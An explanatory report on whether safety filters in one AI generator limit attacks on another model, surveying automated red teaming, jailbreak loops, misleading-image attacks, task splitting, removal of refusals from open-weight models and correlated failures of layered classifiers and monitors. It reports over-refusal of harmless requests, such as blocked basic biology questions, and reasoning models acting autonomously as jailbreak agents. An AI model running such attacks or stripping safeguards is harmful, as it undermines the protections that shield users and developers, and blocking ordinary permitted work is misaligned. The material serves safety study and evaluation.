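# Do safety filters in one AI generator limit attacks on another AI model?

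## What does it mean to attack one AI model with another?

Attacking one AI model with another means using the output of one AI system to make a second system misbehave or misjudge. For example, an attacker can have one chatbot write a request meant to get another to explain something it normally refuses to explain, or have an image generator make a picture meant to be misread by another AI system. Researchers do this routinely, mostly to find faults before other people do, but others can use the technique too.

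A *generator* is an AI system, such as ChatGPT or the image tool DALL-E 3, that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The *helper tool* is the generator an attacker uses to produce material for an attack, and the *target model* is the AI model the attacker wants to make misbehave or misjudge. *Tool chaining* is using the output of one AI tool as input to another to reach a goal. Much tool chaining is innocent, such as when a designer has a chatbot write the description for an image generator.

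Companies that run AI generators try to prevent harmful use, so a generator may refuse to help an attacker before the attack reaches the target model. How much this refusal protects the target depends partly on what produces it.

### Where a safety filter can sit

A *safety filter* is anything that stops a generator from giving harmful output. The developers of leading closed models often combine changes to the model's training, classifiers that check content, and enforcement of usage rules (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

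The earliest safeguard is added in training, when a developer takes a language model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it further on example answers and people's ratings of its answers. This teaches the model to decline certain requests, so the refusals come from its own parameters rather than a separate program. The training is imperfect because no set of examples covers every way of asking. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model give output it was trained to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes developers training against known jailbreaks while attackers look for others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's model Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

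A classifier, by contrast, is a separate and usually smaller AI system that checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks the ones it flags. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one way to build them. The developer writes rules in ordinary language for what content is permitted and restricted, uses the rules to produce labelled examples, and trains the classifier on those examples. Listing permitted content matters as much as listing restricted content, because otherwise the classifier blocks too many harmless requests. The developer can revise the rules when a new threat appears.

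In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says it deliberately sets its classifier to block some cybersecurity requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier reaches only those requests. As a result, programmers doing ordinary work are blocked more often.

Rules for accounts work on a longer timescale. According to OpenAI's developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily cut off a customer's access to certain models when the customer's traffic passes set thresholds for suspicious activity. If the customer is a business that gives each of its users a separate identifier, only the user concerned may lose access; otherwise, all of its users may. Customers can appeal, and security professionals can apply for wider access through a reviewed programme. An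 account's history can also tighten the other filters. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk, and with GPT-5.6, OpenAI could apply extra checks in ChatGPT because of what the same user had recently done in Codex, its coding tool. Account rules can therefore catch a pattern that no single request would reveal, but they apply only within one company's products, so a ban at one company does not by itself close an account at another.

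*Defence in depth* means arranging several protections so that an attack must get past all of them. Anthropic uses the phrase for its combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later analysis of misuse, and the phrase fits fairly well within one product. It is much less clear that it fits when the helper tool comes from one company and the target model from another.

### Three ways to turn a generator on a model

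The oldest of these chains uses one text model to attack another. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a helper language model to write questions for a chatbot built on the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, and a classifier to mark offensive replies. From a one-line instruction, the helper wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. That percentage is an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. Studies count it differently, so their figures are often not comparable. The researchers then trained the helper by rewarding it when the chatbot's reply was offensive, and in the most aggressive version the rate passed 40%. In that version, 78% of the helper's questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

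That question isn't offensive. Only about 2.3% of the untrained helper's half million questions were themselves offensive, so a filter that checked the helper's output for offensive language would have let nearly all of them through.

More recent attacks of this kind aim at jailbreaks and proceed by trial and error. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) uses three language models: an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt, the target answers, the judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses both the answer and the score to write a better prompt. Much of what the attacker writes is human-style persuasion, such as role-play or emotional appeals. For each harmful request, the paper's experiments count an attack as successful if any of up to 25 tries works. Success depends heavily on the *capability gap*,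 the difference in general ability between two models, usually measured by a benchmark score. The success rate drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

Pictures can also be used to attack a *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input. Such models tend to treat words in a picture as evidence about what the picture shows. *QuISE* (2026) traces this observation back to 2021, when Goh and colleagues found that a misleading label could override the object actually depicted. In *SceneTAP*, Cao, Xing and colleagues (2024) asked a vision-language model the colour of a white towel, with the word "gray" written at different points in the photograph. The model got the colour wrong when the word was near the towel. In their full method, a language model picks the misleading word and a plausible spot for it, and an image generator paints it into the scene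 so that it looks natural. The researchers also printed the results, set them up in real places and photographed them again, and the new photographs still misled ChatGPT-4o.

The picture doesn't need to contain any words. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022), Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal used an image generator to make realistic pictures of flies and tested them on a standard image classifier, a simpler target that only names what is in an image. The classifier mistook the fly for a bee in 0.0014% of the pictures. When the fly was on a flower, it made this mistake in 0.72% of them, roughly 500 times as often. An image filter would be very unlikely to block a picture of a fly on a flower.

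In the remaining chain, the helper is a coding assistant that writes a program to search for the target's weak points. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, set out to break a published defence against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong. GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code from his instructions, and the attack showed that the defence gave no more protection than having no defence. In this kind of attack, the target receives only the inputs that the program finds, never the helper's own text. Carlini supplied the ideas himself, but that is no longer necessary. *Claudini* (March 2026) reports that coding agents devised new attack methods without human involvement, and that these outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

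### When no model is the target

Combining models to cause harm is sometimes also described as attacking one model with another, but it is a different practice. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied attackers who use several models to make something harmful, such as a program with a deliberate security hole. In *task splitting*, the attacker divides a harmful task into parts and gives each part to the model best suited to it. A strong model does the difficult but innocent part, and a weaker model with few safeguards does the easy but malicious part. The attacker doesn't jailbreak either model. The combinations succeeded far more often than either model did alone.

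In task splitting, the victim is a person or a computer system, not an AI model. The only AI filters involved are therefore those of the tools doing the work, and the strong model's filter has no harmful request to refuse. In the other chains, the target model has its own protections, and the helper's filter might add to them.

### Why open-weight models change the picture

Everything said so far about filters assumes that the company stays in control of its generator. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters, or "weights" (the numbers set during training), can be downloaded, run privately and altered. Such models are very useful to researchers and small companies, who can study them, adapt them to neglected languages and keep sensitive data on their own machines. But each kind of filter depends on a control that the developer gives up by releasing the weights.

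Classifiers are separate programs, so a person running the model at home can leave them out. Account rules don't apply, because running the model at home requires no account. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them, and further training can undo the refusals. Casper and colleagues say that with enough such training anyone can undo the safeguards of any model, so protective techniques can at best make the job laborious. They also report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist whose makers specifically trained them to disable the safeguards, so an attacker may not have to do this training personally. An *unfiltered model* is an open-weight model that has no refusals, or whose refusals somebody has removed.

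Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because it does not control the copies people already have.

Developers can partly address tampering by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for a tamperer to recover. Casper and colleagues find the evidence for this approach encouraging for whole fields of science, such as the biology relevant to weapons, but discouraging for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. The approach is less promising for persuasive prompts, because writing them draws on general skill with language, and it's difficult to see what a developer could leave out of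 the data to remove that skill while keeping the model useful.

How much ability a model loses when its refusals are removed has to be measured. This mattered in practice to Panfilov and colleagues because safety-trained models typically refuse to act as attackers. Earlier researchers had avoided this problem by choosing models with little safety training. Panfilov's group instead began by removing the refusals from 22 models.

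### Where the practice came from

*Red teaming* means testing a system by attacking it, and for chatbots people used to do this by hand. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. The usual response to such incidents was to pay people to think up provocations in advance. Perez and colleagues had access to one collection of 2,598 opening questions written by people. The AI model they used could write many times that number, and its best questions were about as difficult and varied as the human ones.

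The idea spread quickly. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) lists several studies from 2023 that generated test prompts by category of harm. It also notes that other researchers found that year that a helper trained on reward tends to repeat whatever has worked, as Gopher's questioner did with invisibility. Methods such as PAIR and TAP, in which the helper revises its prompt after each reply from the target, also appeared in 2023.

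Developers now use AI models to attack their own models when preparing a release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions new rounds of automated red teaming, with the company's latest internal attackers, before the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The same activity therefore serves defenders and attackers, and a public model that refused every request to write an attack would hinder both.

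### Does the helper's filter protect the target?

If a helper refuses and the attacker has no other way to get the material, the refusal adds an obstacle in front of the target's own defences. But the attacker may be able to switch to another tool, which is called *substitution*. The refusal then only delays the attacker and leaves them with a replacement that may do some things less well. Filters that an attacker must pass one after another therefore work very differently from equally good filters on alternative routes. The question is whether a helper's filter protects the target or only makes the attacker change helper.

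An episode from June 2026 suggests a way to measure how much safety filters limit such attacks. Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company now proposes to rate a jailbreak partly by how much it lets the user do beyond what widely available tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this jailbreak minor, since the US government had put Fable 5 under export controls because of it. The measure is still sensible, and it applies equally well to refusals, because a refusal can hold an attacker back only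 to the extent that the best tool still available is worse than the model that refused.

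## When do separate filters add up, and when does only the weakest count?

Suppose a harmful request has to get past three filters, and each filter lets 10% of such requests through. If the filters fail independently, so that getting past one makes it no easier to get past the next, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of the requests get past all three. This multiplication is the main argument for defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the common picture of Swiss cheese, in which each layer of defence is a slice with holes and an accident normally happens only when the holes line up.

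Adding up the protection from each layer is right only if the attacker has to pass every layer and the layers fail independently. People often recommend layers without checking either condition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says, "Everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth."

Now suppose the three filters belong to three different generators, any of which could produce what the attacker needs. An attacker who tries them all fails only if all three refuse, so the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, compared with 10% if only one of the generators existed. Adding a fourth generator with no filter raises the chance to 100%, however strict the other three are.

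Jones and colleagues describe this kind of attacker formally. In each round, the attacker looks at everything produced so far, picks any model from a set, and sends it a prompt. The attacker wins if some output meets the goal and loses after a fixed number of failed rounds. Adding a model to the set can't hurt this attacker, and making one model stricter matters only if the attacker had a use for that model.

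### A worked example

Real alternatives are rarely equally good, so the effect of a helper's filter usually falls between these two cases. In an invented example, a filtered helper accepts 10% of requests for attack material, and the material it produces works on the target 60% of the time. An unfiltered model accepts every request, but its material works only 30% of the time.

One try with the filtered helper succeeds 0.1 × 0.6 = 6% of the time, and one try with the unfiltered model succeeds 30% of the time, so the attacker uses the unfiltered model. Without its filter, the better helper would have succeeded 60% of the time, so the filter cuts the attacker's success rate from 60% to 30% even though an unfiltered model is available. The rate would fall to 6% only if the attacker couldn't switch models.

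A more careful attacker asks the better helper first and switches only after a refusal. This succeeds 6% of the time through the first helper and 0.9 × 30% = 27% of the time through the second, for a total of 33%. More generally, let *p* be the share of requests the filtered helper accepts, *f* the success rate of its material and *u* the success rate of the unfiltered model's material. If asking is free and *u* is below *f*, the attacker succeeds with probability *pf* + (1 − *p*)*u*. Compared with having no filter, the attacker has lost

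(1 − *p*)(*f* − *u*),

which is the refusal rate multiplied by the difference in quality. In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 percentage points. A helper that refuses everything gives no protection if the alternative is just as good, and a large difference in quality gives none if the helper never refuses.

### What retries do

Attackers can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *s*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. The invented example then looks like this:

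| Tries | Filtered helper only | Unfiltered model | Better helper without its filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 27% | 83% | 99% |
| 20 | 71% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

An attacker stuck with the filtered helper still has a 71% chance of success after 20 tries. For an attacker who can switch, the benefit of the filter is the difference between the last two columns. It falls from 30 points to 16 and then to less than a tenth of a point, so worse material hardly matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

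This makes limits on retries important, and the company that runs the target is in the best position to set them. It can suspend an account after a few suspicious attempts, while nobody can limit how many prompts an attacker writes with a model running at home. Limits on retries also make the helper's filter more valuable, because an attacker with five tries has more reason to want good material than one with five thousand.

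The 71% figure assumes that each try is independent. If a 6% success rate means that 6 requests in 100 always work and the other 94 never do, then 20 tries still give 6%. The real figure is probably between the two. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked a small open-weight model with 100 harmful requests and found that the choice of request accounted for 69% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. Repeating a hard request therefore achieves less than the formula predicts. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

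Published attack success rates are also based on widely different numbers of tries. Panfilov and colleagues allow up to 25, while one of Anthropic's internal tests allows the attacking model up to 400 calls to the target.

### Layers around a single model

Within one service, an attacker can't choose which protections to face, and extra layers measurably help. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) tested one simple layer, a few paragraphs of safety instructions that the model receives along with the conversation, on eight open-weight models and GPT-5.5. An attack counted as successful on a harmful goal if it drew a severe violation within eight turns, with up to three retries. The instructions cut the average success rate of a strong existing attack from 0.896 to 0.608, though the paper's own attack still reached 0.706 against the same instructions.

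Instructions reduce harmful responses more when nobody is trying to trick the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results for plainly harmful requests in seven languages. Without instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them. With the instructions used on the Claude.ai website, the figure was 99.53%, so the share of harmful responses fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%. Refusals of harmless requests on sensitive subjects rose from 0% to 0.34%. Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers it normally adds.

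Some of the most detailed published results on classifiers come from the January 2026 follow-up to *Constitutional Classifiers*. The first stage of its system is a *probe*, a detector that uses very little compute and monitors the protected model's internal activity. Exchanges that the probe flags go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None found one jailbreak that got all eight answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. On real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the first version of the method.

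An attacker has to fool only one of the two stages, because an exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. The number of checks in a service may therefore not equal the number an attacker has to beat. The false-alarm rates multiply, because the system blocks a harmless exchange only if both stages flag it. Anthropic's researchers can therefore set the first stage to flag far more than the system should block. In an earlier two-stage version, the first stage sent about 10% of all traffic to the second.

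The same researchers also counted high-risk flaws per query, defining such a flaw as an attack that got more than five of the eight questions answered with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to an older system, or one in about 53,000. In two newer designs they found 2 in 226,000 and 5 in 569,000, or about one in 114,000 for each. With unlimited queries, somebody will eventually find such a flaw, but an account that sends a hundred thousand queries about weapons gives the company many chances to notice it.

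Results for cybersecurity are similar. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent it more than 6,500 requests, but never got a complete working exploit from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers did get one by also using a second, less capable model. The safety layers around Fable 5.1 could not control what the other model did.

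### The price in false refusals

A company could make any filter stricter by blocking more, so a low attack success rate needs to be read alongside the rate of false refusals. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even "What is protein?" set off the filter. The safeguards lowered the model's measured accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. This reduced blocked biology requests by about 85% in the company's own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

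When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user normally still gets an answer, because the system passes the request to a less capable Claude model. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently, so its performance was nearly identical to that of the fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filter removed only the extra capability that Fable 5.1 has over Opus 4.8. An attacker who switches to a rival's model as good as Opus 4.8 loses about as much.

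### When layers fail together

The multiplication at the start of this section also needs the layers to fail independently. Filters fail in a correlated way when the requests that get past one tend to get past another as well. For two filters that let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the same requests, with correlation *ρ* between their failures, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

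If two filters each let through 10%, together they let through 1% when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second filter adds nothing.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much layering safeguards helps by putting seven around Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot with weak safety training. Without safeguards, their main attack succeeded 74% of the time. A guard model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers reduced this to 3% by itself. Five of the other six safeguards had no detectable effect. Together, those six let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. The combination was weaker than separate tests had suggested. When the researchers attacked each of the six on its own, only 47% of the harmful requests got past every one.

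Multiplying the attack's separate success rates against the six safeguards would have given about 14%, which is far too low. If all six safeguards did nothing, the attack would succeed 74% of the time against each one and against all six together, yet multiplying the rates would give 16%. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguards are in place. In this experiment, differences in difficulty explained 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model, but only 34% on a model with stronger safety training.

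Two more results from this study suggest that adding layers may not fix weak ones. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, although only 60 of them had drawn a refusal with any single safeguard in place. The guard model's strength also depended on the attacker. When a language model rewrote its own prompts, the kind of help a helper tool can give, the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%, even though this attack used one thirtieth of the search budget.

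Models trained in similar ways may overlook the same things. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied checks on AI agents, which can take actions such as deleting a database. The test set included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their mistakes were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. When one of the judges was combined with 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, only 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their mistakes were independent.

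Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' geometric mean miss rate. The two judges were equivalent to 1.32 layers, while the rules and the judge were equivalent to 2.06. Using a judge from another company hardly helped. Pairing a DeepSeek model with each of the other judges gave the equivalent of between 1.31 and 1.43 layers.

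Fixed rules aren't necessarily better filters. They missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for, even though nobody in the study was trying to get round them. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang claims only that the study found no link between the rules' mistakes and the judges' mistakes, not that they are independent. Some of the overlap between judges also comes from hard cases rather than similar training, though estimates of that share range from 32% to 62% depending on the method. Still, the results are a good reason not to count two language models as independent layers just because they come from different companies.

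Similar training can lead models to refuse the same requests, which weakens a stack of filters but makes a set of interchangeable generators harder to exploit. If three generators each let 10% of requests through and refuse exactly the same ones, an attacker who tries all three gets 10% through, instead of the 27% expected if their refusals were independent. An unfiltered model removes that advantage because it doesn't share the refusals.

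### What the evidence has to show

How far a helper's filter protects a target depends on three quantities. The first is how often helpers refuse the requests attackers would really make. Helpers that refuse most openly harmful requests may still accept a request for an innocent-looking picture or program.

Another factor is how much worse the best remaining alternative is at producing material that works. This gap changes as tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a serious software flaw from 2021. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have counted as severe. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw. A refusal can lose its value in the same way, even if the model that refuses doesn't change.

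The last is the money, equipment, skill and time needed to switch. An attacker may need most of these only once, to set up the new tool, whereas worse material is a disadvantage in every attack. In the invented example, a success takes 3.3 tries on average with the unfiltered model and would take 1.7 with the better helper if it had no filter. That difference hardly matters if the target allows thousands of attempts, but it could decide whether the attack succeeds if the target's company suspends accounts after two or three.

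## Do language models refuse to write attacks on other models?

Some language models refuse most requests to write an attack on another model, while others almost never refuse. Published refusal rates range from about 85% for GPT-4 to 0.04% for a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. Researchers reported most of these rates incidentally, when they were testing a target model and the model they had chosen as attacker refused to write the attacks.

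Nearly all of them used a version of the loop of attacker, target and judge, in which the attacker keeps trying until the judge finds an answer sufficiently harmful or the turns run out. In Rahman and colleagues' system, the attacker receives the judge's verdict after every turn, whereas other systems show it only the target's replies. The loop can run without supervision. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses such a loop to test two of Anthropic's recent models, with a panel of judges so that a single judge's mistake doesn't count as a successful attack.

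Writing an attack is a different task from answering a harmful question. The attacking model has to write a prompt that would persuade another model to explain a crime, but it doesn't have to explain the crime itself. A developer who trained a model to refuse to explain crimes may not have trained it to refuse to write such prompts. Developers also can't treat every request for an attack as malicious, because red teaming depends on these requests.

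### How often attackers refuse

The highest refusal rate comes from *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a pilot study by an independent researcher. In preliminary experiments, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. This figure is rough, and GPT-4 was three years old by then. Because of these refusals, Owiredu-Ashley trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,724 examples to write the attacks. That model still refused three times in the 15 conversations of the main experiment.

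Rahman and colleagues also found, in their October 2026 study, that most of the models they tried refused to write attacks, even when told the purpose was red teaming. Only the Qwen-3 models complied consistently across 100 harmful goals, so the researchers used those as attackers. With Llama-3.3-70B as the attacker, the system produced a usable attack for only 16%, 21% and 17% of the goals against three targets, and most of those attacks were weak.

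Sometimes the Llama model refused. When the goal was a defamatory article claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin, it replied that planning such a thing would be unethical and possibly illegal. At other times it filled in the required form, including a plan and a next message, but the message made no real attempt to get past the target's defences. The conversation could then go on for many turns without an attack. Rewording the instructions made these empty attacks less common, but not rare enough for the model to be useful. They are also hard to detect automatically, because researchers often identify refusals by looking for stock phrases, as *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) does for targets, and an empty attack may not contain any.

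*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise counts of refusals. The researchers used *self-play*, in which one model learns by playing both sides of a game. The model first acts as attacker, rewriting a request to make it harder to handle safely, and then as defender, answering the rewritten request. Training rewards whichever side wins. The researchers sampled thousands of attacks from each of five models during this training and used another language model to identify the refusals.

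| Model playing attacker | Refusals | Attacks sampled | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,144 | 4,527 | 25.27% |
| The same model with its refusals removed beforehand | 339 | 4,705 | 7.21% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct | 3 | 3,121 | 0.10% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 2 | 4,691 | 0.04% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct | 5 | 4,698 | 0.11% |

Llama kept refusing even though refusals earned it no reward as an attacker. Liu and colleagues think its safety training carried over into the attacker's role because both roles share the same parameters. They also point to Llama's known tendency to refuse too much. Shared parameters can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen models share theirs in the same way and hardly ever refused. Llama's refusals also varied between training runs. By step 200, one run had begun to refuse its rewriting tasks, including a harmless one about the rise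 of the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, while a comparable run refused none at that step.

The 7.21% is surprisingly high for a model whose refusals had been removed. During self-play, however, the model's share of safe answers to openly toxic prompts in one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 84.6%. It was therefore relearning to refuse as a defender, which probably explains at least some of its refusals as an attacker. Without that defensive training, it would presumably have refused less often.

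A 25% refusal rate does little to stop an attacker who can ask again. If refusals are random, each attack takes 1.3 requests on average. At 85% it takes 6.7, which is still few for an automated program. But a model that refuses to help with a particular goal is likely to refuse again. The attacker then needs a different model, which is easy to get because models such as Llama and Qwen can be downloaded.

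Switching to a model that doesn't refuse could weaken the attacks if the models that refuse are also the better attackers. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical safety, provides limited evidence of this. Researchers told Claude Sonnet that it was a red-teaming researcher and had it attack another Claude model. Claude Sonnet refused increasingly often as the conversations went on, but at the second turn, 49.4% of the target's answers were unsafe, compared with 28.3% when the attacker was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

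### Four reasoning models that took the role

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) met much less resistance in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, later published in *Nature Communications*. They used four *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in private notes before they answer. The researchers gave the models written instructions and a harmful goal, then left them to conduct the conversations by themselves. They didn't train the models or remove their refusals.

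Each of the four attackers tried 70 harmful requests on each of nine target models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, for a total of 2,520 conversations. The attacker had ten turns in each conversation. The requests covered seven categories, such as cybercrime and weapons, with ten requests in each. Three language models scored every answer from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

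The study's best-known result is an attack success rate of 97.14%, which means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring answer in at least one pairing of attacker and target. There were 36 pairings, so each request was tried in 36 conversations. The figure doesn't mean that 97% of conversations ended in a jailbreak, or that any one attacker could get 97% of the requests answered.

The rates are much lower when counted by single answer. Of the seven categories, cybercrime had the highest share of answers with the top score, at 7.89%, and drugs had the lowest, at 2.31%. These percentages understate the attackers' strength, because an attacker typically spends its first turns on harmless conversation and needs only one harmful answer. The 97.14% figure is relevant to someone who can try every combination, but a company that wants to know how well its own model resists attacks needs the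 rate for that model.

Studies also differ in what they count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* reviews 76 red-teaming studies, of which the largest group, 23, used definitions from earlier work, while 18 relied on existing models to decide. Because definitions differ, Hagendorff and colleagues decline to compare their success rate with those of other studies.

The four attackers differed widely, both in how many requests they got answered and in what they did during the conversation.

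| Attacker | Requests with a top-score answer, out of 70 | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 (90%) | Withdrew after succeeding, or summarised what the target had written |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 (87.14%) | Kept asking for more detail |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 (71.43%) | Often thanked the target and stopped |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 (12.86%) | Gave away its tactics, or confused its role |

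DeepSeek-R1 did show signs of safety training. When it recognised that the target had given a harmful answer, it sometimes cited ethical or safety concerns and withdrew, although its instructions told it to continue. Because the harmful answer was already in the conversation, a refusal at that stage could only limit how much more the attacker collected.

The targets varied just as much. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-score answer on 90% of the 70 requests, compared with 61.43% for GPT-4o, about a third for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's o4-mini, and 2.86% (two requests) for Claude 4 Sonnet. The attackers' persuasion clearly mattered, since DeepSeek-V3 gave top-score answers to only 4.28% of the same requests when the researchers asked directly. But Claude 4 Sonnet's own defences held almost every time, even against four willing attackers.

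These results have some limits. Every request counts equally, even though picking a lock is less serious than printing counterfeit money. The researchers also checked only some of the answers for accuracy, so a top score means that an answer looked complete, but not necessarily that it would work.

It's less clear why these four models accepted a role that GPT-4 and several Llama models refused. Their developers may not have trained them to refuse it. The wording of the instructions probably matters too, because Hagendorff and colleagues tested and refined it extensively before the experiment. A refusal rate measured with one set of instructions is therefore a poor guide to how a model would respond to an attacker who keeps revising them. Two of the four, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, run on their companies' own servers, where classifiers and account rules could also have stopped the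 work but didn't.

### Willing attackers that fail

Qwen3 235B accepted the attacker's role but was bad at it. It often alerted the target by announcing which questions it was about to ask or explaining its strategy. Sometimes it misunderstood its task and tried to prevent the jailbreak. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a similar failure by the older Qwen2.5-14B, which added commentary that revealed the attack's purpose, so the target refused outright.

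Yet the Qwen-3 models in Rahman and colleagues' study did well. Even the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, had an average success rate of 0.65. The study's software did much of the work that Qwen3 235B had to do alone in the other study. It kept a record of the conversation, stored tactics from earlier attempts and returned to a promising point after a failure. The two studies used different targets and measures, so comparing their figures doesn't show how much the software contributed.

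Training a model to attack doesn't guarantee that it will keep attacking either. In early runs of up to 30 turns, Owiredu-Ashley's trained attacker began to stray from its goal after about 15 turns and to copy the target's helpful tone. By turns 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its "thoughtful insights". Owiredu-Ashley attributes this to training the model on single messages rather than long conversations with a polite opponent. The main experiment limited conversations to ten turns, partly to avoid this problem.

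### How refusals distort safety tests

When the attacker refuses, the target looks safer than it is. Suppose a target gives in to 40% of the attacks it receives, but the attacker refuses to write 85% of them. A tester who records every refusal as a failed attack will measure a success rate of 0.15 × 40%, or 6%. More generally, if *s* is the true success rate and *r* the attacker's refusal rate, the measured rate is

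(1 − *r*)*s*.

Dividing by 1 − *r* counts only the attacks that took place. This correction works if the missing attacks would have succeeded as often as the others, but that is doubtful because refusals tend to concentrate on particular subjects. For example, all three refusals by Owiredu-Ashley's trained attacker came in conversations about malicious code, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the target.

Those few refusals could have changed the ranking of the targets. The attacker jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 in one of five each. One more success would have tied Gemini with Claude, and Gemini faced fewer attacks than its number of turns suggests, so Owiredu-Ashley warns against comparing the rates. The paper says Gemini lost three of its ten possible turns, but five conversations of up to ten turns allow as many as 50, so the share lost was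 smaller than the paper implies. With one conversation for each combination of goal and target, the ranking would be uncertain even without the refusals.

Owiredu-Ashley suggests that Gemini's refusals may have reactivated the attacker's remaining safety training. If so, refusing firmly gives a target some extra protection, but only against an attacker that retains some safety training. Three refusals are far too few to establish this.

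The error did more damage in *MultiTurnPSB*. The software could not recognise when Claude Sonnet refused to write an attack, so it sent the refusal to the target as if a user had written it. The judge then scored the target's replies to these messages, which contained no attack, along with the rest. This made the results for the third and fourth turns unreliable, leaving the second turn as the only reliable measurement. The study recommends that testers add explicit detection of attacker refusals.

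Judges can add to the error because they are usually safety-trained too. Owiredu-Ashley points out that a judge may refuse to assess a harmful answer or score it too low, and either would again make the target look safer.

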